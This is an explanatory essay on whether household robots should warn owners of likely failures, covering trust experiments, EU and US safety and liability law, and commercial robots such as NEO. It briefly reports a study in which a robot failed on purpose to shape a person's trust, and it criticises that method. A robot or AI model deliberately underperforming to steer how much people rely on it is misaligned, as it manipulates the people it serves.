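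Records don't guarantee the truth, because the sensor may be wrong. If glare makes a dry vase look wet, an explanation that matches the robot's records will still give a false cause. Consequences are predictions, so they can't be checked against a log in advance. The staged failures that Pathak and Krishna recommend for testing diagnoses can also be used to test explanations, especially in pairs, such as a wet vase and a dry one that is too heavy. If the robot gives water as the cause both times, its explanation doesn't depend on what went wrong.

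### A full message for the vase

With all six parts, the robot's message might be:

"The vase is wet. I've dropped five of the last ten wet glasses I carried, usually while raising my arm. If the vase falls, it will shatter on the tiles where your daughter is playing. I'll leave it on the table for now. You could dry it and let me try again, or put it up yourself."

Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes:

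| Part removed | What the owner loses |
|---|---|
| Cause | Very little, since "wet glasses" and "dry it" give it away |
| Odds | Any idea whether a drop is an even bet or a freak accident |
| Way of failing | The moment to watch for, if the robot goes ahead |
| Harm | The link to the child, which the owner may not make while thinking about the vase |
| The robot's next action | The knowledge that there is no rush, so the owner may run in from the garden |
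| The owner's options | A way to get the job done, though many people would think of a towel |

The cause is the easiest part to leave out here, but only because other parts repeat it. If the robot never mentioned water, the owner would not know how to improve the odds.

The full message takes about 20 seconds to say, which is too long for most jobs. The robot could shorten it to "That vase is wet, and I drop about half of the wet ones. It could shatter next to your daughter. Could you dry it first?" The question implies that the robot is waiting, and the owner needs to know how the robot might fail only if it is going to try. If the owner says, "No, just take it," the robot can add, "Then please move her away first. It usually slips when I raise my arm."

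## What warnings do to trust and use

The full message about the wet vase takes up 20 seconds of the owner's time, so it ought to improve what happens next. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Owners notice the warning, understand it and believe it.
2. They rely on the robot less for the risky job, but no less for the jobs it does well.
3. This change leads to better results.
4. They still want to use the robot afterwards.

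A warning can fail at any of these steps, so their success rates multiply. Suppose owners take in 90% of the warnings, act on 60% of those, and prevent the damage in 80% of the cases where they act. The warnings then prevent 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%, of the damage. If the warnings put owners off so much that they return the robot, it will do no more damage in their homes, but they will also lose its help.

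Acting on a warning helps only if the owner has a better alternative. If a robot drops half of the wet glasses it handles, an owner with steady hands should take over, but one with a tremor might drop more than the robot does.

### A trial with a simulated robot

Conlon and colleagues tested most of this argument in a 2022 trial. They recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. At any time, people could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Their map showed only the robot's surroundings and where it had already been. The task failed if the robot fell into a crater. Patches of debris pushed the robot off course only when it was driving itself.

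Every participant did some tasks without a report. In the other tasks, a line above the map gave the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". One group got informed reports, which came from the robot's simulated runs, and the other got labels the software picked at random. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and the rest had one that chose about half of its moves at random.

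Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. For someone who didn't want to drive, aborting was therefore better than letting the robot try only if the robot was more than 60% likely to fail.

Significantly fewer tasks failed with informed reports than with no report. The paper reports a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association from 0 to 1). But the printed chi-squared of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives a V of √(19.8/904), or about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treated all tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

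People also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so fewer failures doesn't necessarily mean more successes. Suppose a robot carrying one vase per trip would break 20 in 100 trips. After its warnings, the owner cancels 30 trips, 12 of which would have ended in a breakage. Breakages fall from 20 to 8, but 18 vases that would have arrived safely are not delivered. If each vase is worth €50, the owner saves €600, so the cancellations are worthwhile unless each of the 18 unnecessary ones costs more than about €33. With €1 cups, the owner saves only €12, and that limit falls to about 67 cents.

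The main comparison left out the random reports, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accurate information and how much came from a line of text making people more careful.

The trial also made the reports hard to miss. Participants read a description of every label and took a quiz before they started, so the results give little idea of how many warnings an owner would take in at home with other noise around.

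### Reliance and stated trust

After each set of four tasks, participants rated how reliable and capable the robot was. Informed reports raised both ratings slightly, but neither increase was significant (p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). Good driving raised both by at least one standard deviation.

Conlon and colleagues suggest that people rated the robot's driving and ignored the quality of its reports. Another possible reason is that a single rating after four tasks averages people's trust across them. An accurate report should raise trust before an easy task and lower it before a hard one, so the average could stay flat even if people's trust had become much better calibrated.

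To measure reliance, the researchers counted who made the moves:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The result is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5.

People let the robot drive much less often when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good", though they sometimes still did. (The informed reports included both negative labels, so the trial's software can't have used the misprinted formula.) *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, a second 2022 paper by Conlon, also concludes from an online navigation task that self-assessments helped people see when to rely on the robot.

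People tended to follow the robot's confidence reports whether or not the reports were accurate. This supports the premise that people adjust their reliance, but a robot that wrongly reported "very bad" confidence would make its owner do unnecessary work, and one that wrongly reported "very good" confidence could lead to a broken vase.

Reliance can differ from stated trust because people have other reasons for using a robot or not. In this trial, driving by hand cost money, so a participant might let a robot they didn't trust drive. At home, an owner with a broken arm may let the robot carry the vase because nobody else can. Another owner may trust the robot completely but arrange the flowers themselves because they enjoy it.

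The control proportion also has weaknesses. It counts every move equally, so if a participant takes over for the two moves beside a crater and the robot makes the other 38, the score is 0.9, even though the participant made all the dangerous moves. A participant who watches the robot make five moves, loses confidence and aborts gets a score of 1, the same as one who relied on the robot throughout.

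In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. An owner who has just knocked over a vase, for example, might rate their trust in the robot differently, even though the robot wasn't involved.

### Feedback while the robot is working

A report before the task can't help if the robot becomes unreliable halfway through. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) tested giving people feedback about the robot's confidence while it was operating. People supervised a remotely operated robot along a set path while avoiding obstacles and doing other tasks. The robot's autonomy had periods of low reliability, and people could change how much control they gave it. Their pay depended on their performance.

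In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco, one of the researchers, reports that 12 people worked without feedback and 16 with it. The feedback made no difference to trust. People who received it divided control between themselves and the robot better, but they also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which fits the earlier case for not mentioning small risks.

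The people who got the feedback were 22 years old on average, and the others were 37, so some of the better control may be due to age. The groups were also too small to rule out a change in trust. The project's final report, which Grantome reproduces, states that status feedback *can* improve trust, but agrees that it increases workload.

Desai and colleagues asked people about their trust during and after the run. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but the questionnaire at the end did not show this. A study that surveys home robot owners only after a month could likewise miss the effects of a bad first week, as well as the owners who stopped using the robot that week.

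In Conlon's and Desai's experiments, behaviour changed but trust didn't change significantly. Wolff, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found nearly the opposite. In a simulated search and rescue mission, people trusted the robot more when it gave them information about its confidence, but that information had no clear relationship to how much they relied on the robot. A designer who wants to know whether warnings prevent breakages should therefore count breakages and takeovers rather than infer them from a trust questionnaire.

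### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence against the argument comes from an evacuation that Robinette, Li and colleagues staged at Georgia Tech and reported in 2016. A robot first guided each of 26 people in an ordinary navigation task, and did so badly for half of them. When the researchers set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke minutes later, all 26 followed the robot.

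In the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), researcher Alan Wagner suggests that the more important question may now be how to stop people from trusting such robots too much.

The experiment is strong evidence that people don't always stop relying on a robot after seeing it fail. It can't show that explicit warnings are useless, because the robot never gave one. Participants had to work out for themselves that a robot that was bad at finding a room might also be bad at finding an exit. If the robot had announced "My map of this building is wrong, so follow the exit signs", they would have known not to rely on it and what to do instead. They might still have followed the robot, but nobody tested this.

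Because everybody followed the robot, the experiment also couldn't measure a small effect of the earlier failure, though the result makes a large one unlikely. If the failure made one person in five refuse, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 people who saw it would still follow the robot.

An alarm and smoke also put people under pressure that the vase's owner doesn't face. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people will act on a warning they have heard. A robot that knows its directions may be wrong should stop giving them, because a warning would leave frightened people to decide whether to follow the robot.

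Other experiments by the same researchers, reported in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), instead found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) then tested ways to repair trust with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people additional reasons to trust it. Each approach worked if the robot used it when next asking people to follow it, but not if it used it immediately after the mistake.

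The timing suggests that a message has more effect when people are about to decide, which is also when a warning should come. But regaining trust is good only if the robot has improved. If its map is still wrong, a well-timed apology leads people to rely again on a robot that may misdirect them. The experiments' different results are also a reason to be cautious about simulations, since people who stop relying on a robot on a screen may still follow a real one through smoke.

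A robot can also influence how much people rely on it through the jobs it does first. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that clears a table with a person. The robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it estimates it from the person's behavior and chooses actions that should lead to the best long-term performance. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, it started with low-risk objects to build trust and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust it.

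The researchers report that calibrating trust in this way improved the team's performance, which supports the idea that people get better results when their reliance on a robot matches its abilities. But failing on purpose is an odd way to inform an owner, who would surely rather be told that the robot is bad with wine glasses than watch it fumble a plastic bottle.

### Admitting a failure that has happened

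Manufacturers could object to warnings because people may not want a robot that keeps telling them what it is bad at. The most detailed recent experiment on such admissions is *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a 2026 study from the University of Melbourne. Its 54 participants each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot called TIAGo, fitting flat pieces together to fill an outline. In each puzzle, the robot placed four pieces and the person placed three.

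The robot failed once in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. There were three kinds of failure:

- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then carried on.
- It put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged.
- It failed to close its gripper, then moved its empty hand as if it were holding a piece.

Eighteen people saw the same kind of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once. Every participant saw the robot show all three levels of awareness. With no awareness, the robot carried on in silence. With partial awareness, it apologised, admitted that something might have gone wrong, and asked the person to fix it if necessary. With full awareness, it named the mistake, apologised, and corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or missed a piece.

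Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went well, to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or grasped at nothing, people trusted it significantly more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none. Full awareness didn't increase trust significantly more than partial awareness, although it came with a repair. When the robot had frozen, awareness made no significant difference to trust.

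According to the paper's discussion, admitting the freeze even *reduced* trust, but the statistical tests don't support this because none of the comparisons for freezing came close to significance. A safer reading is that a robot gains little by apologising for a pause that people may have taken for thinking time.

Participants' comments help to explain why admitting a mistake was beneficial. When the robot was silent, some didn't know whether they should step in. When it asked for help, some were happy to fix the piece, but others thought the robot should have fixed it itself. A home robot that has put a vase on the wrong shelf should therefore move it if it safely can, and otherwise ask for help.

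The experiment can't separate the effect of the admission from that of the apology that came with it. It also didn't measure reliance, because people had to let the robot place its pieces whatever they thought of it. Each person spent about 30 minutes with the robot in a single session, and none of its failures could break anything.

### Which failures damage confidence

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, from March 2026, asked how much harm a failure does if the robot doesn't apologise or explain. The researchers, from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, showed online videos to 326 people. A robot arm was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. (A person was controlling the arm remotely, but the viewers didn't know this.)

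Before each video, viewers bet $2 of their payment either on the robot or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the rating a plus sign for a bet on the robot and a minus sign for a bet on the coin. A viewer who first bet on the robot with a confidence of 4 and then on the coin with a confidence of 3 went from 4 to −3, a change of −7. These are the average changes after the first video:

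| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze, then returned to its resting position | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A video of a success with no failure raised the score by 1.31. The ranking of the failures is uncertain because only about 30 people saw each video, and the overall difference between the failures was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05). The difference between videos with and without a success was much clearer.

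Freezing did a lot of damage here but little in the puzzle experiment, even though both robots froze for 15 seconds. This is probably because the puzzle robot then finished its move, while the robot in the video gave up. When the video continued until the bottle was in the bin, freezing did no harm. An owner will probably forgive a robot that hesitates with the vase if it then finishes the task.

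The thermos needs a different explanation. 42% of viewers thought that the robot had succeeded, even though they had watched it throw away something useful and leave the bottle on the table, so its score isn't good evidence that viewers didn't mind the mistake. If the robot had pointed out its mistake, its score would probably have fallen. A designer who judged the announcement by the score alone would remove it, even though it would have given viewers a more accurate idea of what the robot could do.

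After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all viewers bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. But people whose first video had contained only a failure still scored lower on average than the others (3.88 compared with 4.58).

So a robot can regain people's confidence by doing the job properly, without an apology. But someone might reasonably bet on a robot that works 60% of the time and still not let it carry a €50 vase. The viewers also watched only short videos involving somebody else's bottle, and couldn't step in when the robot reached for the thermos.

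### Warning of a failure that may come

Neither of these 2026 studies tested a warning, and good results for admissions may not apply to warnings. By the time a robot admits that it has dropped a vase, the owner has usually seen the pieces, so the admission is unlikely to lower their opinion much further. Unlike an admission, a warning comes early enough to prevent the damage, but it may reveal a weakness the owner had never noticed, and it looks unnecessary if the robot then carries the vase safely.

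In the puzzle experiment, the experimenter gave all participants a general warning beforehand that the robot might make minor errors and could detect some of them. Trust still fell by almost a point after the first failure. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether trust would have fallen further without the warning.

The experiments that compared robots with and without warnings give little support to the objection that warnings reduce acceptance. Guests were more willing to use the restaurant robot again when it announced its hearing problems. When a robot brought a Sprite instead of a Coke, people lost slightly less trust in it if it had warned Chris beforehand. In Conlon's trial, reports that were sometimes very negative didn't lower stated trust. But the restaurant and Coke studies have the weaknesses described earlier, and Conlon's participants received positive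 reports as well as negative ones.

Warnings also don't remove the effect of failures that still happen. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021), 15 people carried a table with a robot whose screen turned yellow when it was getting into a dangerous position and red if nobody corrected this. Seven still had a failure, either by steering so close to an obstacle that the robot stopped or by ending the task too early. Their average trust afterwards was 3.07, compared with 4.16 for the eight who had no failure. Everyone had the same warning lights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lights helped. It also can't rule out that people who already trusted the robot less steered it worse.

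Ratings at the end of one visit are a weak test of whether people will keep using a robot. Repeat visits are a better measure, and *Signal or 'Noise'* has a little data on them. Its coffee robot stood in a university hallway for about three weeks. The robot made frequent mistakes, but 14 of the 39 completed visits were repeat visits, by seven people. It didn't warn people about its mistakes, so nobody knows whether warnings would have brought more or fewer customers back.

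None of these experiments followed the same people through weeks of warnings from a physical robot that could damage their belongings. Researchers would learn most by putting the same model of robot in many homes, having it warn only half of the owners, and recording breakages, cancelled jobs and how often people still used it after a few months. If warnings cut failures from 20% of risky jobs to 10%, researchers would need about 200 such jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because jobs in the same home tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

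## What manufacturers must disclose and what a warning cannot excuse

Machine-safety law sets the order in which manufacturers must deal with a risk, and informing the user comes last. The manufacturer would therefore still be responsible for a gripper that drops half of the wet glasses it holds, even if warnings halved the number of broken vases.

### Design, then protection, then information

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, tells manufacturers to apply three principles "in the order given":

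1. Eliminate the hazard through the design or, if that isn't possible, minimise the risk.
2. Add protective measures against the risks that the design can't eliminate.
3. Inform users of the risks that remain, and of any training or protective equipment they need.

For the wet vase, softer rubber on the fingers belongs to step 1. A sensor that detects slipping and makes the arm set the vase down belongs to step 2, and the spoken warning to step 3. Suppose the robot would otherwise drop 50 of every 100 wet glasses. The rubber prevents 90% of the drops, the sensor prevents 80% of the rest, and warnings prevent 43%, as in the example in the previous section:

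| Measures | Drops per 100 wet glasses |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Warning only | 28.5 |
| Rubber only | 5 |
| Rubber and sensor | 1 |
| Rubber, sensor and warning | 0.6 |

With these invented figures, a manufacturer that relied only on the warning would leave owners with more than 23 drops in every 100 that better rubber would have prevented. Better rubber also prevents drops when nobody is listening to the warning.

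The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so the three steps cover a child being cut by broken glass but not the cost of the vase. It also requires designers of control systems to take particular care that nothing the machine is holding can fall.

If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement, the machine must still come as close to it as possible. A warning that the robot may drop wet glass would be defensible if no known gripper could hold it, but not if a rubber that costs a few euros would give it enough grip.

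Manufacturers must also plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee. An owner in a hurry will sometimes hear the warning and answer, "No, just take it." If a child is sitting under the shelf, the robot should wait until the child moves instead of warning the owner and then obeying.

### Which robots the machinery rules cover

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly such an appliance, and a one-armed robot that carries vases might be too, since the regulation doesn't define the term's scope. The low-voltage rules also require information for safe use but have no counterpart to the clause on planned actions described below. Robots that clean railway stations or wait at tables are not domestic appliances, so the exclusion doesn't affect them.

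### The manual and the robot's own messages

Most of the information that the Machinery Regulation demands belongs in the instructions for use. The table applies its main requirements to a robot that carries vases, assuming that the regulation covers it:

| Information | In the manual | From the robot in operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is for, and known ways of misusing it | Required | Not required |
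| Remaining risks of injury, such as broken glass | Required | Required where a warning is necessary |
| A fault that endangers people while nobody is supervising the robot | Required: what to do after a breakdown | Required: a sound or light signal |
| What the robot is about to do, and why | Not required | Required for some robots, "where relevant" |
| A shelf that is too high, with no danger to anyone | Not specifically required | Not required |
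| The chance that the robot will drop the vase | Not specifically required | Not required |

The duty to communicate planned actions comes closest to the 2022 recommendation. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operates with varying levels of autonomy must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a form that operators can understand.

This is still much less than the Ulm group proposed. "I'm putting the vase on the shelf because you asked me to" covers the action and the reason without mentioning that the glass is wet. The clause protects only operators, meaning the people who run, clean, repair or move the machine, so it does not protect a child under the shelf. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a robot whose neural network stops learning before it is sold.

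The regulation also limits how much a robot should say, because information for controlling a machine must be easy to understand and not overload the operator. If non-professionals will use the machine, the manual must suit the level of general education that the manufacturer can reasonably expect them to have.

A manual can't replace messages during the task, but a buyer can learn from it before the first job that the robot handles wet glass badly. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026) reports a provisional agreement to allow digital instructions in more cases, while keeping safety information on paper where consumers risk serious harm. Paper would let an owner with a dead phone check the safety information if the robot starts to smoke.

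### The AI Act and its postponement

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its expected accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it.

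Both articles are about information for "deployers". The term covers a hospital that runs a delivery robot, but not people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as the vase's owner.

A robot's AI can count as high-risk in two main ways. It can perform a safety function, such as detecting a child in the arm's path, in a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or it can have a use that the Act lists as high-risk. Emotion recognition is on that list, so a companion robot that tries to read its owner's mood could qualify even if its AI performs no safety function.

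In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery from most of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's and give a consistent level of protection. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, points out that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full.

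The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Functions that only assist users or add convenience don't count. This gives manufacturers a reason to describe a wet-glass check as a convenience, but the check is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

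### Dates as of December 2026

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no postponement of that date among the amendments up to July 2026.

The new Product Liability Directive takes effect within days. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the directive's cut-off forward by one day, so some older summaries give the wrong date.

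| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| Old Machinery Directive | Machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for listed uses such as emotion recognition | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for AI in other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
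| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

A station-cleaning robot that goes on sale in February 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation, including its clause on planned actions where relevant. EU rules may not require the manufacturer to state the expected accuracy of the robot's AI for another year and a half.

### Liability when a warning was given

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Through national laws, it makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products cause, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that products now include software and AI systems. A faulty update to a robot's grasping software can therefore lead to a claim, just as a faulty gripper can.

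Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to one of the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

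Suppose two robots each drop a wet vase, and in each case a shard cuts a child. Both had warned the owner. The first robot had hard plastic fingers, although suitable rubber was cheap and well known. The second had rubber fingers and a slip sensor, and nobody could have prevented its failure at reasonable cost. The family has a much stronger case against the maker of the first robot, and the warning does little to weaken it. But if the second robot had given no warning, that alone could have made it defective, since courts consider instructions and warnings among other things.

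The 1985 rules excluded property damage below €500, which ruled out a claim for a €50 vase. The new directive has no such threshold, so it also helps people with smaller losses, although few owners would go to court over €50.

### What the technical standards ask for

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for service robots. Its first edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots and was still current in June 2026, when a second edition was in final draft. According to BSI, the British standards body, the second edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots.

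The 2014 edition follows the same order as the Machinery Regulation. For each hazard, it covers safe design, then protective measures, then information for use, which is mainly markings on the robot and a manual. The standard also treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, so a manufacturer that follows it has to consider what happens if the robot mistakes wet glass for dry.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, puts more weight on what the robot can explain. It sets separate levels for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. These are the levels for users:

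| Level | What the user gets | Example for the vase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with examples of its behaviour | A manual with a page on wet glass |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which the owner tries out different objects |
| 3 | An explanation of what the system has just done, on request | "Why did you put it down?" |
| 4 | An explanation of what the system would do in a given situation, on request | "What would you do if the vase were wet?" |
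| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user and the situation | The robot mentions the water before it lifts the vase |

A robot can reach level 4 without ever volunteering a limit, so the owner has to know what to ask. Level 5 comes closest to the 2022 recommendation, but its continuous commentary would bring back the interruptions discussed earlier. For most homes, answers on request plus a few well-chosen warnings would be more useful than level 5. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer can choose that mix.

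### The United States

American courts used to give warnings more weight. The American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, allowed a seller to assume that users would read and follow a warning. If following the warning made the product safe, the product was not defective. Under this rule, the maker of the robot with plastic fingers could have argued that "Dry all glassware first" was enough.

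The institute's 1998 restatement largely abandoned that position. Under it, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as the rubber fingers, existed, whereas the test under the EU directive is the safety people are entitled to expect. State courts differ in how closely they follow either restatement.

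US law also requires a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard to report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, generally within 24 hours. If dozens of owners reported cuts from glasses their robots had dropped, the company might have to file a report, but this duty wouldn't require the robot to tell users about the problem before it next handled a glass.

### How home robots on sale handle unfamiliar tasks

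NEO is a humanoid robot for the home, made by 1X. The Robot Report lists it at $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, and says a $499 monthly subscription is planned. When the robot went on sale in October 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported that it could not yet fold laundry or load a dishwasher by itself. A remote operator had to control it for every task while looking into the home through its cameras. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had been open about this in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.

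A later software update changed how NEO handles new requests. According to 1X's press release, the user gives a prompt by voice or text. The robot uses what it sees to generate a video of what it might do next, and a second model turns the video into movements. The company says this lets NEO act autonomously even on tasks and with objects it has never encountered.

A robot that can turn any prompt into an action may still fail at the task. Large general-purpose policies tend to fail much more often on new tasks than on familiar ones, as noted earlier, so NEO's owner needs to know how likely it is to succeed as well as what it can attempt. The robot could help by showing the owner its generated video of the plan before it touches the vase. But a video of a perfect delivery would be misleading if the model had never learned that wet glass slips.

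NEO has an Expert Mode for harder jobs. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, operators wearing virtual-reality headsets take over at times the user schedules and work through the user's list of tasks. Users can also keep the robot out of parts of the home. This is a sensible way to give people control over when a stranger can see into their home. But the user also decides which tasks are too difficult for the robot, so they need good information about its limits to write the list.

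Børnich has named some of those limits, saying that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. If the software enforces the rule about hot things, the design removes the danger of spilled soup, but a rule that is only in the manual is a warning that an owner can ignore.

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that another maker, the Chinese company Unitree, has told customers that most tasks will need remote operation to train its robots. An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues that 1X would have to be upfront about when a person is in control. Someone who schedules a remote session knows when that will be, but a guest who arrives halfway through doesn't learn it from the schedule. A light or a sentence from the robot would tell them both.

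EU disclosure rules differ depending on whether an AI or a human operator controls the robot. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required AI systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, unless it is obvious. If a human operator sees personal information through the robot's cameras, data protection law applies instead, and the company must tell people how it uses their data.

If a company sold such a robot in the EU as machinery, three provisions of the Machinery Regulation would matter in particular:

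- A lost wireless connection must not create a danger, so the robot would need a safe response if the operator's link failed while it was carrying a vase.
- Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. An advertisement could not show the robot serving boiling soup if the manual forbids hot objects.
- Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". That is hard to reconcile with a robot that, in Børnich's words, could learn "nearly anything you could think to ask".

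The third provision gives manufacturers a practical reason to state a robot's limits. To define the robot's task, they have to decide what it should not attempt, and they can then tell the owner about those limits.

### Do warnings shift the blame to users?

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift driver whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault. Ståhl and Romani, who represent European trade unions, argue that responsibility must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. They also criticise the machinery exemption in the Digital Omnibus, arguing that standards can't create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee.

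A robot that warns its owner aloud could make this problem worse. The new liability directive allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A log entry such as "Warned: vase wet, child near. Owner replied: just take it" is much stronger evidence of fault than a sentence on page 60 of a manual, which the owner may never have read. If a court put 40% of the blame for a €1,000 injury on the injured person, the manufacturer would pay €600. The manufacturer would therefore have a reason to make the robot warn about everything, and owners would soon stop listening.

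But a robot that gave no warnings would leave owners worse off in a different way. They know things the robot may not, such as that the vase belonged to a grandmother or that the child is about to wake up, and they can't use that knowledge without a warning. They would also be like the forklift driver in Ståhl and Romani's example, which is partly a complaint about missing information, because the driver learned of the system's limit only when it failed to brake.

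It is better to keep the warning but limit what it can excuse. The warning should count against an owner only if they understood it and had a realistic alternative, and if the manufacturer had already dealt with the risks it could reasonably avoid. For example, an owner with a tremor who lets the robot carry a vase because they would drop it themselves hasn't accepted the blame for damage caused by the robot's hard plastic fingers.

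The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of robots with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that they can prove compliance if authorities ask. An injured person can ask a court to order disclosure under the liability directive, but this is slow and expensive. Manufacturers could let owners see the same log the company would use in its defence, including the sensor readings behind each warning and the warnings the robot failed to give.
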